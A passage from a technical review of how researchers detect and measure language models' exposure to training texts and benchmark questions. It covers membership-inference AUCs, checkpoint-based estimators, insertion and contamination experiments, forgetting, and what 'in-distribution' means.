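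The best of 18 methods had an AUC of 0.68, averaged over the three stages and four model sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Zlib, one of the oldest methods, and a newer method that learned from labelled examples both reached this score. The results varied greatly with the type of text. This table shows the average AUC of the methods whose overall AUC was at least 0.60.

| Text | Stage | AUC | Copies per member |
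|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o (academic papers) | Pretraining | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | Pretraining | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| DCLM (web pages) | Pretraining | 0.62 | 9.00 |
| GSM8K | Midtraining | 0.88 | 6.00 |
| MATH problems with worked solutions | Post-training | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| GSM8K problems with worked solutions | Post-training | 0.90 | 1.25 |

CheckMIABench doesn't include the curated mathematics, but that explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks. On pretraining text alone, the best method in OLMo-Detect still averages 0.61, while no method in CheckMIABench scored above 0.521. Repetition may explain some of the remaining gap, since the web pages appeared nine times on average. Shi and colleagues argue that repetition can't explain the high scores for mathematics, because the MATH problems had far fewer copies than the web pages. But a count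 of copies can miss the same problem in another format, and OLMo 2 used GSM8K in midtraining as well as post-training.

The filter is another likely cause. It removed non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, but the matching did not require members to share equally few phrases with other training documents. A member can therefore contain passages that the model learned from other documents, which lowers its loss even if the model learned nothing from the member itself. Counting words wouldn't reveal this, because two texts can use the same words while only one contains common phrases. A researcher could test this by applying the 13-token filter to the members too, ignoring each member's own copies, and measuring how far the AUC falls.

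Poor matching can raise or lower the score, depending on the method. When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members from OpenWebMath with random ones, the AUC for plain loss rose by 0.29, while the AUC for Zlib fell by 0.31. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction.

### Estimating the effect of an exposure

An AUC measures how well exposure can be detected, but a researcher may want to know how much exposure changed the model's predictions. Lesci and colleagues define this effect as the log-likelihood the model assigns to a text after training on it, minus the log-likelihood it would have assigned had it not trained on that text. The second quantity is counterfactual, so the researcher has to estimate it from other texts.

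Let *S*(*c*) be the average score at checkpoint *c* of a group of texts that the model trained on, and let *U*(*c*) be the average score of a group that it did not train on. The simplest estimate uses the unseen group in place of the counterfactual:

effect = *S*(*c*) − *U*(*c*).

This difference estimator is correct on average if the texts are independent draws from one distribution and the model trained on a random subset of them. It fails if one group was easier to begin with, which can happen when developers deduplicate only the training text.

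Checkpoints allow a correction for this. Let *b* be the last checkpoint before the exposure. Without the exposure, the seen group would have started from *S*(*b*) and improved as the model improved in general. The change in the unseen group, *U*(*c*) − *U*(*b*), is an estimate of that general improvement. The counterfactual score is therefore approximately

*S*(*b*) + *U*(*c*) − *U*(*b*).

Subtracting this from the actual score, *S*(*c*), gives the difference-in-differences estimator:

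effect = [*S*(*c*) − *S*(*b*)] − [*U*(*c*) − *U*(*b*)].

For example, suppose the average scores per token are as follows.

| Group | Checkpoint 80,000 | Checkpoint 81,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on between the two checkpoints | −2.400 | −2.360 | +0.040 |
| Held out | −2.450 | −2.440 | +0.010 |

At checkpoint 81,000, the simple difference is 0.080. But the first group was already 0.050 ahead before the model trained on it. Its expected value without the exposure is −2.390 and its actual value is −2.360, so the estimated effect is 0.030.

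The second estimator assumes parallel trends, meaning that the groups' scores would change by the same amount on average if the model trained on neither. The groups no longer need to be equally difficult. The assumption fails if the model trains on near-copies of the held-out texts between the two checkpoints, because the held-out scores then rise too and the estimate of the effect is too low.

The estimator also assumes that an exposure has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the same text violates this assumption. The starting score, *S*(*b*), then already includes the effect of the first exposure, so the estimator measures the effect of one more exposure. With a published order, the researcher can check for earlier copies. They can also use text from later in the stream as the unseen group, so that both groups have been through the same deduplication.

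Lesci and colleagues applied the second estimator to the deduplicated Pythia models, using 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the text between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each group. Their main results cover the first pass, up to step 95,000. These results apply to groups of texts, since the estimated effect for a single text would be mostly noise.

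Exposure raised the score at the next checkpoint, and the increase was larger earlier in training. The size of this immediate effect followed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The effect then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. It was larger and lasted longer in larger models, and it did not last in the 70-million-parameter model. By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the groups seen most recently showed the strongest. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well.

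Biderman and colleagues had earlier concluded that training order has little influence on memorisation in Pythia. They tested the first 64 tokens of each sequence and found that memorised sequences were spread through the run about as evenly as expected by chance. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the measures and statistics used. The two findings are compatible if recent exposure makes a text slightly more probable without enabling the model to recite it. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured small correlations between likelihood and training order, which support this reading.

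### The same text in different orders

All the comparisons so far use different texts for the two groups. With several runs on the same corpus in different orders, a researcher can compare results on the same text between runs that have seen it and runs that have not reached it yet. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs for this kind of work, nine for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original run, each size has ten runs on the standard Pile, and the release includes the data order for each run.

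Suppose run A trains on a passage at step 20,000 and run B trains on it at step 110,000. At step 60,000, only A has seen it. Run A might be the better model overall, so the researcher also needs passages that only B has seen. If A's average score is 0.05 higher than B's on the first set and 0.01 higher on the second, the estimated effect of exposure is half the difference between those two gaps, or 0.02. This calculation cancels out A's general advantage of 0.03, and the difficulty of each passage cancels out because both runs are scored on the same passages.

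The final checkpoints are also useful because each standard run leaves out about 10% of the Pile, and a different shuffle leaves out a different 10%. A passage that appears only once in the Pile is missing from one run in ten on average, and about 65% of such passages are missing from at least one run. Models trained without a given text are normally expensive to produce, but the release already includes them.

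The researcher still has to find the passage separately in each run. As van der Wal and colleagues explain, a new seed changes the packed sequences and their order, so a passage may be whole in one run and split in another.

In most of the new runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. The release page, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, also lists six runs with 160 million parameters, of which three change only the data order and three change only the initial weights. The first three are best for studying exposure, while the others show how much two runs can differ with the same data in the same order.

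That variation is large for individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared different runs' answers to multiple-choice science questions and found that agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means all answers match. If one run answers a question correctly and another doesn't, the difference is therefore weak evidence that only the first had trained on it. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss during training and are best left out. The models are small, so the effects of exposure are likely to be small.

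### Looking up membership instead of inferring it

These comparisons can detect small effects because they average over many texts, which isn't possible when the question is about one benchmark item. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with an almost ideal comparison model, which differed only in a small set of inserted documents, the method identified only 3.8% of documents seen once while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. At those rates, if a model had trained on 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the method would find about four of them and wrongly flag about nine others.

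Researchers who infer membership from a model's outputs also have little control over what counts as a match. Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens in training texts with random ones and ran the loss method on the altered texts. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of real non-members, the method classified none of the altered texts as members, even when only one token had changed. A search can allow for such changes by accepting partial matches, and it shows the researcher which words matched.

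When the stream is public, searching it is therefore the better way to decide whether the model trained on an item. Another researcher can find and correct the search's mistakes, such as a missed paraphrase or a wrong index, by reading the same files. Researchers still need the model's outputs to measure the effect of the exposure. Public streams also let them judge how far to trust membership inference on models whose data is private.

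## How the number and timing of exposures change a model's predictions and scores

A lookup can show that a model trained on a test question at steps 12,208 and 80,400, but not whether either exposure changed the model's answer. To find that out, researchers add texts to the training data and compare the results with those for a model trained without the texts, or for similar texts that were left out. The results seem contradictory at first, because a single copy raises a test score in some experiments, while the effect of 144 copies disappears in others.

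### Swapping documents into a published run

Banaei and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute finished pretraining this model with a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, or 23,852 steps, and published the data, code and seed. The researchers could therefore recompute the order of the training data and repeat the stage from the same starting checkpoint with a few of the 4,096-token chunks replaced. The Allen Institute's original model, trained without the replacements, served as the counterfactual.

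The replacements were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange's question-and-answer sites. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents that were similar in source, length and difficulty for the model before the stage began. They flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens in the stage.

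The main comparison uses 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document exactly once. To make sure that the documents in this comparison were new to the model, all the pretraining and midtraining data was searched for shared passages of 40 words or more, and the 156 candidates that had one were replaced.

If *L*(*d*) is the average log-likelihood per token of document *d*, the gain from the altered run is

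*τ*(*d*) = *L*(altered run)(*d*) − *L*(original run)(*d*).

The estimated effect of an exposure is the average difference in gain between the two documents of a pair:

effect = (1/*N*) Σ [*τ*(inserted document) − *τ*(held-out document)].

This is a difference-in-differences estimate, with two runs in place of two checkpoints.

Two of the inserted documents could not have affected the model. OLMo's loader ignores the loss on any chunk in which a short run of tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row, and each of these documents consisted of one such chunk. A lookup would still find both in the training stream and count two exposures.

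### The effect of one exposure

One exposure raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). A gain of that size makes a 200-token paragraph about 83 times as probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

The effect varied widely between documents, with a standard deviation across pairs of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. When Banaei and colleagues tried to identify the inserted documents by their gain, the AUC was 0.767, and the detection rate was the 3.8% mentioned earlier, at 1% false positives. At those rates, if 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would be a member. Using only the altered model's loss, without the original run for comparison, gave an AUC of 0.519.

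With a separate threshold for each source, the method found 52% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. The average effect was almost the same (0.0251 and 0.0232), but the gains varied less among the posts, which made the shift easier to detect. Averaging over documents also helps, and thirteen matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on one side of the pairs.

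Test questions may be harder to detect than whole documents. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, similarly compared the contaminated 8-billion-parameter Hubble model with its clean counterpart. For questions that appeared once, the AUC was between 0.529 and 0.560 on three benchmarks. Length probably explains part of the gap. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of their longer arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096 tokens. The Hubble exposures were also spread over a run of 500 billion tokens, which means that, on average, far more training followed them.

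### Gains on text that was never inserted

The held-out documents gained, and the arXiv papers gained the most, so training on the exact text is not the only thing that matters.

| Source | Average gain of documents never inserted (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 |

arXiv papers that the model never trained on gained about 0.042, and inserting a paper once added another 0.0232. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and would have gained nearly two-thirds of that without being inserted.

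The most likely cause is the other arXiv papers, which supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Training on more academic papers probably made the model better at predicting new ones. Technical differences may also have contributed. Banaei and colleagues used 16 GPUs, while the Allen Institute used 256, and some of the code for the model's calculations also differed. The largest gain is in the source with the most inserted text, which suggests that the data mattered more, but the experiment can't fully separate the two causes. Data order is an unlikely explanation, because two Allen Institute runs with different orders differed by only 0.0001 on the same kind of text.

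This makes it risky to compare two models on one suspicious text. An arXiv paper that the altered model never saw should still gain about 0.04 between the original and altered models, so a gain of that size is not evidence of exposure. Adding more papers makes the mistake worse. In over 99.9% of trials, a set of 13 arXiv papers looked like training data when compared with StackExchange posts, even though the researchers had inserted neither the papers nor the posts. The comparison texts have to come from the same source as the text in question.

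### Up to 32 copies

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers more than once, at different points in the stage. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

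The growth must eventually slow, because a text can't have a probability above 1, but it showed no sign of slowing by 32 copies. More copies also made individual papers easier to identify. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share identified rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, except for 32 copies, which had 40.

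Banaei and colleagues also found that another exposure had nearly as much effect on pages the model had already seen as on new ones. They inserted Wikipedia pages that the model had trained on in both pretraining and midtraining. One more exposure added 0.0164 nats per token, compared with 0.0182 for newly written pages. Four copies of a paper placed within 1% of the stage had an effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread across it.

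### Why the final checkpoint hides forgetting

At the end of the stage, documents inserted near the start showed about as large an effect as those inserted near the end. This might suggest that the model forgets nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

The checkpoints saved during training show that this is wrong. For each document, the effect was close to zero until the model trained on it, then jumped, and then declined. Both runs used the same data after the insertion, so the decline can't be due to the original run catching up.

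| Time of insertion | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect left (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage. Early updates changed the weights a lot, so early documents had a large immediate effect, but thousands of later updates removed most of it. Late documents had a small immediate effect that was nearly all retained. These differences almost cancel, so early and late documents affect the final checkpoint about equally, which makes exposures look permanent. Banaei and colleagues warn that this depends on the learning-rate schedule, and a different schedule could favour early or late documents.

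Averaged over all the documents, 68% of the first measured effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the first measurement came an average of about 495 steps after the exposure. Some of the effect had already faded by then, so the real losses are larger than these figures show.

Both models then went through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe, after which 89% of the remaining average effect was still present. But the correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so a document that stands out in the base model may not stand out in the post-trained model.

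These measurements come from one small model and one stage of its training. The researchers did not repeat the preceding 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They inserted thousands of documents together, so they did not measure the effect of a single document on its own. Each document also began at the start of a training sequence, which may have made it easier to detect than ordinary text.

### From log-likelihood to test scores

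A rise in log-likelihood doesn't necessarily change a test score. Multiple-choice scoring usually counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. If the correct answer's log-likelihood is 2 nats below a wrong answer's, an exposure that raises it by 0.2 nats leaves the score unchanged.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured the effect on scores directly. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages, and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks along with the correct answers. They repeated some groups of questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random points in training, and held out another 10,000 questions.

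Each model in the following table was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 DeepMind model whose developers found that this ratio made good use of a fixed amount of computation. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 36 exposures | 144 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
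| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

(The original table labels the 36-exposure column as 32, but the description of the method gives 36.)

Four exposures raised the largest model's score by more than 15 points. In early tests with a single exposure, the difference was often one or two points, too small to distinguish from noise.

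The held-out questions are a fair comparison only if the inserted ones don't reveal their answers. Bordt and colleagues found near-copies within and between all the benchmarks they used. One question in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, describes a toy boat pushed to shore by waves and asks what the waves transfer. A question in MMLU asks what a wave transfers. They removed thousands of such questions. A model then trained with heavy contamination scored 42.2% on the held-out set, and one trained with none scored 41.9%.

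Exposure raises scores more in larger models and less after longer training. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four exposures added about 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 at 1.6 billion. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 exposures added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but made no detectable difference after training on 15 times the optimal number.

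### How further training removes the advantage

The longer runs could have weakened the effect because the copies were further apart or because the model forgot them. To separate these explanations, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into a long training run of a 124-million-parameter model. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on every group of inserted questions. After 12.5 billion, it scored no higher on any group, including the questions it had trained on 144 times.

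When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens for the rest of the run, instead of on new text, the difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. A model that makes many passes over a small corpus may therefore remember its early exposures better than one that trains on new text throughout.

They also found the largest effects for questions whose copies happened to be spread evenly through a run, even larger than for questions that came mostly near the end. Banaei and colleagues found almost no benefit from spacing, but they compared only 60 pairs of papers with closely spaced copies, in a single stage with a falling learning rate. The two results are hard to compare, and neither reliably establishes how much spacing matters.

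The same team then tested a full-sized model by training OLMo 7B, from step 300,000, on four copies of every question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary training data, which they report as 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. No significant difference remained on ARC-Easy or on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. The model kept about 2 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of everyday objects.

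OLMo 1B gained 15 points and lost 96% of them within 1% of the remaining training. The larger model took roughly 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount, which is also the ratio of the models' sizes. Two models are too few to establish a general law.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In simplified form, the update is

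*θ*(*t*) = (1 − *γ*(*t*)*λ*) *θ*(*t* − 1) − *γ*(*t*) *g*(*t*),

where *θ* is the weights, *γ* the learning rate, *λ* the strength of the decay, and *g* the direction of the update. The update from step *s* shrinks again at every later step, so the share of it left at step *T* is

(1 − *γ*(*s* + 1)*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*(*T*)*λ*).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of *λ* = 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update, so 5% of it is left after 100,000 steps. Using this calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo 7B's training had almost vanished by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimate that this was true of the updates from the first 10%.

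Weight decay can't fully explain the forgetting, because the small models forgot faster than the formula predicts and still forgot with weight decay turned off. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the formula predicts that even the earliest updates would lose less than 10% of their size by the end of the stage, but the measured effect of early documents fell by 79%. Most of that loss must come from later updates changing the same weights.

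In these contamination experiments, forgetting means only that the model no longer scores measurably higher on the questions it trained on. Those questions can still affect its weights, because early data shapes the weights from which all later updates start. By combining many texts, Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the order of data from the first half of a Pythia run in a checkpoint from near the end.

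### A replication with OLMo 2

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the contamination experiment with the same benchmark questions, as one of ten experiments in a single training run. The run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal number. Four exposures raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 raised it by 19. In the earlier experiment, a model of almost the same size trained on far less text gained about 16 points from four exposures and 43 from 144.

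The replication also found substantial forgetting, but it wasn't complete. Some of the questions appeared only early in the run. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the model still did significantly better on those it had seen 144 times. It also did better on those it had seen four times, but not on those it had seen 12 or 36 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions weren't equally difficult. If so, unequal difficulty could also explain the 1-point gain from four exposures in the main experiment.

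They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the effect of contamination again grew with model size. Running ten experiments together saves much computation, but one experiment could influence another. They tested for this by briefly training an existing checkpoint on each experiment's data separately, and found no significant interference.

### Random copy counts in the Hubble models

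The Hubble experiment is larger. Wei and colleagues inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256) into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, then trained 1- and 8-billion-parameter models on each corpus. The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single inserted copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the trivia question set PopQA. With the same number of copies in 500 billion tokens, the effects were weaker on nearly every kind of inserted text. The 8-billion-parameter models showed effects with fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models did.

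The number of copies needed to detect an effect depends on what the researcher measures. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage significantly lowered the loss, but the model recited passages word for word significantly more often only with 16 or more copies. A researcher who tested only for recitation would have missed the effect of four copies.

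To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. When they appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread across the whole run.

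In this run, later exposures had larger effects at the end of training, even though the learning rate was falling here too. One reason may be the amount of training that followed the early copies. After the first quarter, the Hubble models trained on at least 75 billion more tokens, beginning at a high learning rate. The midtraining stage that Banaei and colleagues studied had only 50 billion tokens and started at less than a fifth of Hubble's peak learning rate. However, the models in this timing test are small, and nobody has repeated it with the 8-billion-parameter model or the larger corpus.

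### Other questions and other wordings

Training on some questions from a benchmark did not help the Hubble models answer questions with zero copies in the training data, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, the contaminated models did worse than the clean ones on such questions. WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. The contaminated models did worse on the partner of a sentence they had trained on than on entirely new sentences, as one would expect if they had learned the wording and ignored the change.

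Testing a question in a different format from the one used in training could also remove the advantage. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Likewise, a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals.

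*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar failure on the MATH benchmark, which requires written-out solutions. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies of the entire test set, up to 3,162 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy dropped to the level of an uncontaminated model, however many copies the model had trained on.

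In other experiments, the benefit carried over to new wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies of invented people, and the models could supply personal details in response to new prompts. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the model trained on exact copies when the prompt gave only the person's name. Bordt and colleagues cite a study in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded questions. In their own experiments, Bordt and colleagues inserted only exact copies, partly because they expected their smaller models to make less use of related text.

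Training on many problems can also improve a model's accuracy on new ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk included 500,000 computer-generated arithmetic word problems, 0.09% of the tokens, in their OLMo 2 run. Accuracy on new three-step problems of the same type rose from 8% to 73%. None of the test solutions appeared in the training problems, so the model had learned something about how to solve them. In a separate test, briefly training an OLMo 2 checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy raised its score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, possibly because the two benchmarks contain similar questions.

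Even a change of file format can weaken the effect of an exposure. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers into the training data as text from their LaTeX source files, then measured the effect on text extracted from the PDFs. It was about 35% as large as the effect on the LaTeX text, with a confidence interval of 10% to 53%. A matching rule may correctly treat the two versions as the same paper, but exposure to one is clearly not equivalent to exposure to the other.

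### Why "seen once" has no fixed effect

Several of these experiments used four exposures, so they are directly comparable. The copies always contained the exact questions and correct answers.

| Model | Training | Gain from four exposures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 7 billion tokens, copies throughout | 5 |
| 1.6 billion | 7 billion tokens, copies throughout | 20 |
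| 1.6 billion | About 32 billion tokens, copies throughout | 16 |
| 1.5 billion (OLMo 2) | 210 billion tokens, copies throughout | About 1 |
| OLMo 7B | Tested immediately after the copies | 17 |
| OLMo 7B | Tested 25,000 steps later | About 2 |

The same entry in an exposure record can therefore correspond to a gain of 20 points or almost none. The questions' share of the training text doesn't explain this difference by itself. In the first two rows, that share is the same, but the larger model gains four times as much. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training length together, four copies made up a share about thirteen times smaller, but the gain rose from 6 to 16 points.

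The OLMo 7B rows differ only in how much training followed the copies. The learning rate also matters because it sets the size of the initial effect and how quickly later updates remove it. An estimate for a particular item needs all of this information, along with the wording and format of the match.

The estimate also requires extrapolation for current models. The largest of these models trained from scratch was the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Olmo 3 7B used about 42 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens in pretraining alone. If the trends continue, a few exposures early in that run would have little effect on the model's scores, while the same exposures in midtraining could affect them much more. No one has tested this by inserting questions into a pretraining run of that length.

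A researcher with the training order can get a better estimate from the model itself. For the paragraph from a novel that Pythia 6.9B trained on at step 80,400, they could collect a few thousand passages of similar length, from other novels, that the model trained on around the same step, and a second group from novels in the unused tenth of the Pile. The difference in average loss between the two groups at the final checkpoint would show how much effect a typical exposure from that point in the run still has, although the effect on this paragraph could be several times larger or smaller.

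## What "in-distribution" means when the training data are known

The novels in the unused tenth of the Pile make a good comparison group because the Pythia run left out sequences at random. Pythia never trained on these novels, but they are in-distribution. When the training data is public, a researcher can check separately whether a text is unseen and whether it is unusual.

### The formal definition

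Let *P* be the probability distribution that produced the training text, and *Q* the one that produced the test text. The test text is in-distribution if *Q* = *P*. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents and tested on new ones. The new documents are in-distribution if the process that generates them is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training documents.

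A text can therefore be in-distribution even if the model never trained on it, and training on a text doesn't make it typical. Suppose Pythia trained once on a faulty web page in the Pile that contains 200 random letters. Such strings would still be a tiny share of the Pile, so a test set made up entirely of them would have a very different distribution from the training text.

Strictly, the definition applies to how someone chooses a set of texts, because any single text could come from many processes. For a single item, a more useful question is how typical the item is, meaning how much of the training text is of the same kind.

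Training text usually comes from several sources. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of ways to choose the proportions, write the training distribution as

*P* = Σ *k*ᵢ*P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the distribution of source *i* and *k*ᵢ is the probability of drawing from it. If the mix is 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% academic papers, a test set of papers alone does not have the distribution *P*, even if every paper is a random draw from the third source. It is in-distribution for that source only.

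Chen and colleagues define each *P*ᵢ by the finite collection of texts that the developers have. Taken literally, this gives zero probability to every text outside the collection, so only texts in the collection could be in-distribution. To cover new text, *P*ᵢ has to represent the process that produced the collection, such as crawling the web and filtering the results. Nobody can write that process down as a formula, but a random split doesn't require one because both parts come from the same process.

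Unused text from the same source is not always a random split. For example, the web pages that the Olmo 3 team dropped for low quality are unseen text from a different distribution than the training data.

### Naming the stage

A model trained in several stages has several training distributions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) studied Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 2 trillion tokens on openly licensed English text. Another team trained Comma for 30 billion more tokens, two-thirds of them Danish, to make DFM Decoder.

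A Danish news story is therefore unlike the original run's data but typical of the continuation's. Danish makes up about 20 billion of the 2,030 billion tokens in the two runs combined, or 1%. Someone who calls Danish text in-distribution for DFM Decoder could be referring to that 1% or to the two-thirds share in the continuation, so they need to name the stage.

Some training methods also change the weights *k*ᵢ during a run. Chen and colleagues describe some that give more weight to sources on which the model's loss is falling quickly, and others that favour sources on which it is learning most slowly. With such a method, text from just before and just after a checkpoint has the same distribution only if the weights stayed the same.

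### Conflicting uses of the term

Researchers often use "in-distribution" in ways that differ from the formal definition and from each other. In some studies it refers to what the model has seen. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small models on artificial sequences that combined 100 facts with ten templates. Each fact was a pair of tokens, and each template specified where the pair went and how to generate the tokens around it. They called a fact in-distribution when it appeared in a template it had been paired with during training, and out-of-distribution in any other template. In one setting, each fact had two in-distribution templates and eight out-of-distribution.

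The models eventually recalled every fact in the templates where it had appeared during training. When each fact had appeared in very few templates, some models never learned to recall it in the others, even though they had trained on the fact and those templates separately. In this experiment, "never seen together" and "outside the distribution" mean the same thing, because the researchers gave the excluded combinations a probability of zero. In a natural corpus, a combination may be missing only by chance.

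Other researchers apply the term to whole corpora. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) counts OpenWebText as in-distribution for GPT-2 because it is an open reproduction of GPT-2's training corpus, and counts SlimPajama and FineWeb as out-of-distribution. GPT-2's loss was about 3.21 nats per token on OpenWebText, 3.39 on SlimPajama and 3.56 on FineWeb. These losses fit the labels, but SlimPajama and FineWeb may be harder for any model to predict. The in-distribution label also doesn't show that GPT-2 saw a given page, since a page in the reproduction may not have been in the original.

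A third use of "in-distribution" depends on domains, which are usually sources such as web pages or code. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call an evaluation "matched" if it has similar domains in similar proportions to the training text. They call it out-of-distribution if the domains don't overlap, or if they look alike but differ substantially in source, format, language or style. FineWeb could count as either for GPT-2, because FineWeb and GPT-2's training text both consist of web pages, but different people collected and filtered them. Chen and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare when studies define domains differently.

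*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, treats a set of images as out-of-distribution because it estimates that at most 5% of them overlap in content with the training data of most open models. But a random sample held out from a well-deduplicated corpus could also have little overlap with the rest of the corpus, and it would be in-distribution by construction.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use typing errors as an example of out-of-distribution input. When they put a typo in 5% of the words in MMLU questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But typos are common on the web, so they are probably not out-of-distribution for Llama. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with such broad training. For a cleaner test, they trained a small model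 on simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos.

The text of a question is also only part of a test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes the scoring rule in the evaluation distribution for language models, along with how people interact with the model and what they want from it. A trivia question may be typical of the training text even if a test that deducts points for wrong guesses is not.

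### From exact copy to absent source

Several cases lie between text the model has seen and text unlike its training data, and they need different evidence. The examples here use the question "Which planet in our solar system has the shortest day?"

| Case | What the training stream contains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question | A match after normalisation, and a training step for it |
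| Near copy | "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" | A partial match, confirmed by reading both texts |
| Semantic duplicate | "Name the planet that takes the least time to turn once." | A search by meaning, then a judgement that both ask the same thing |
| Same source | Other questions from the same quiz site | Source labels, and a record of how the developers chose the pages |
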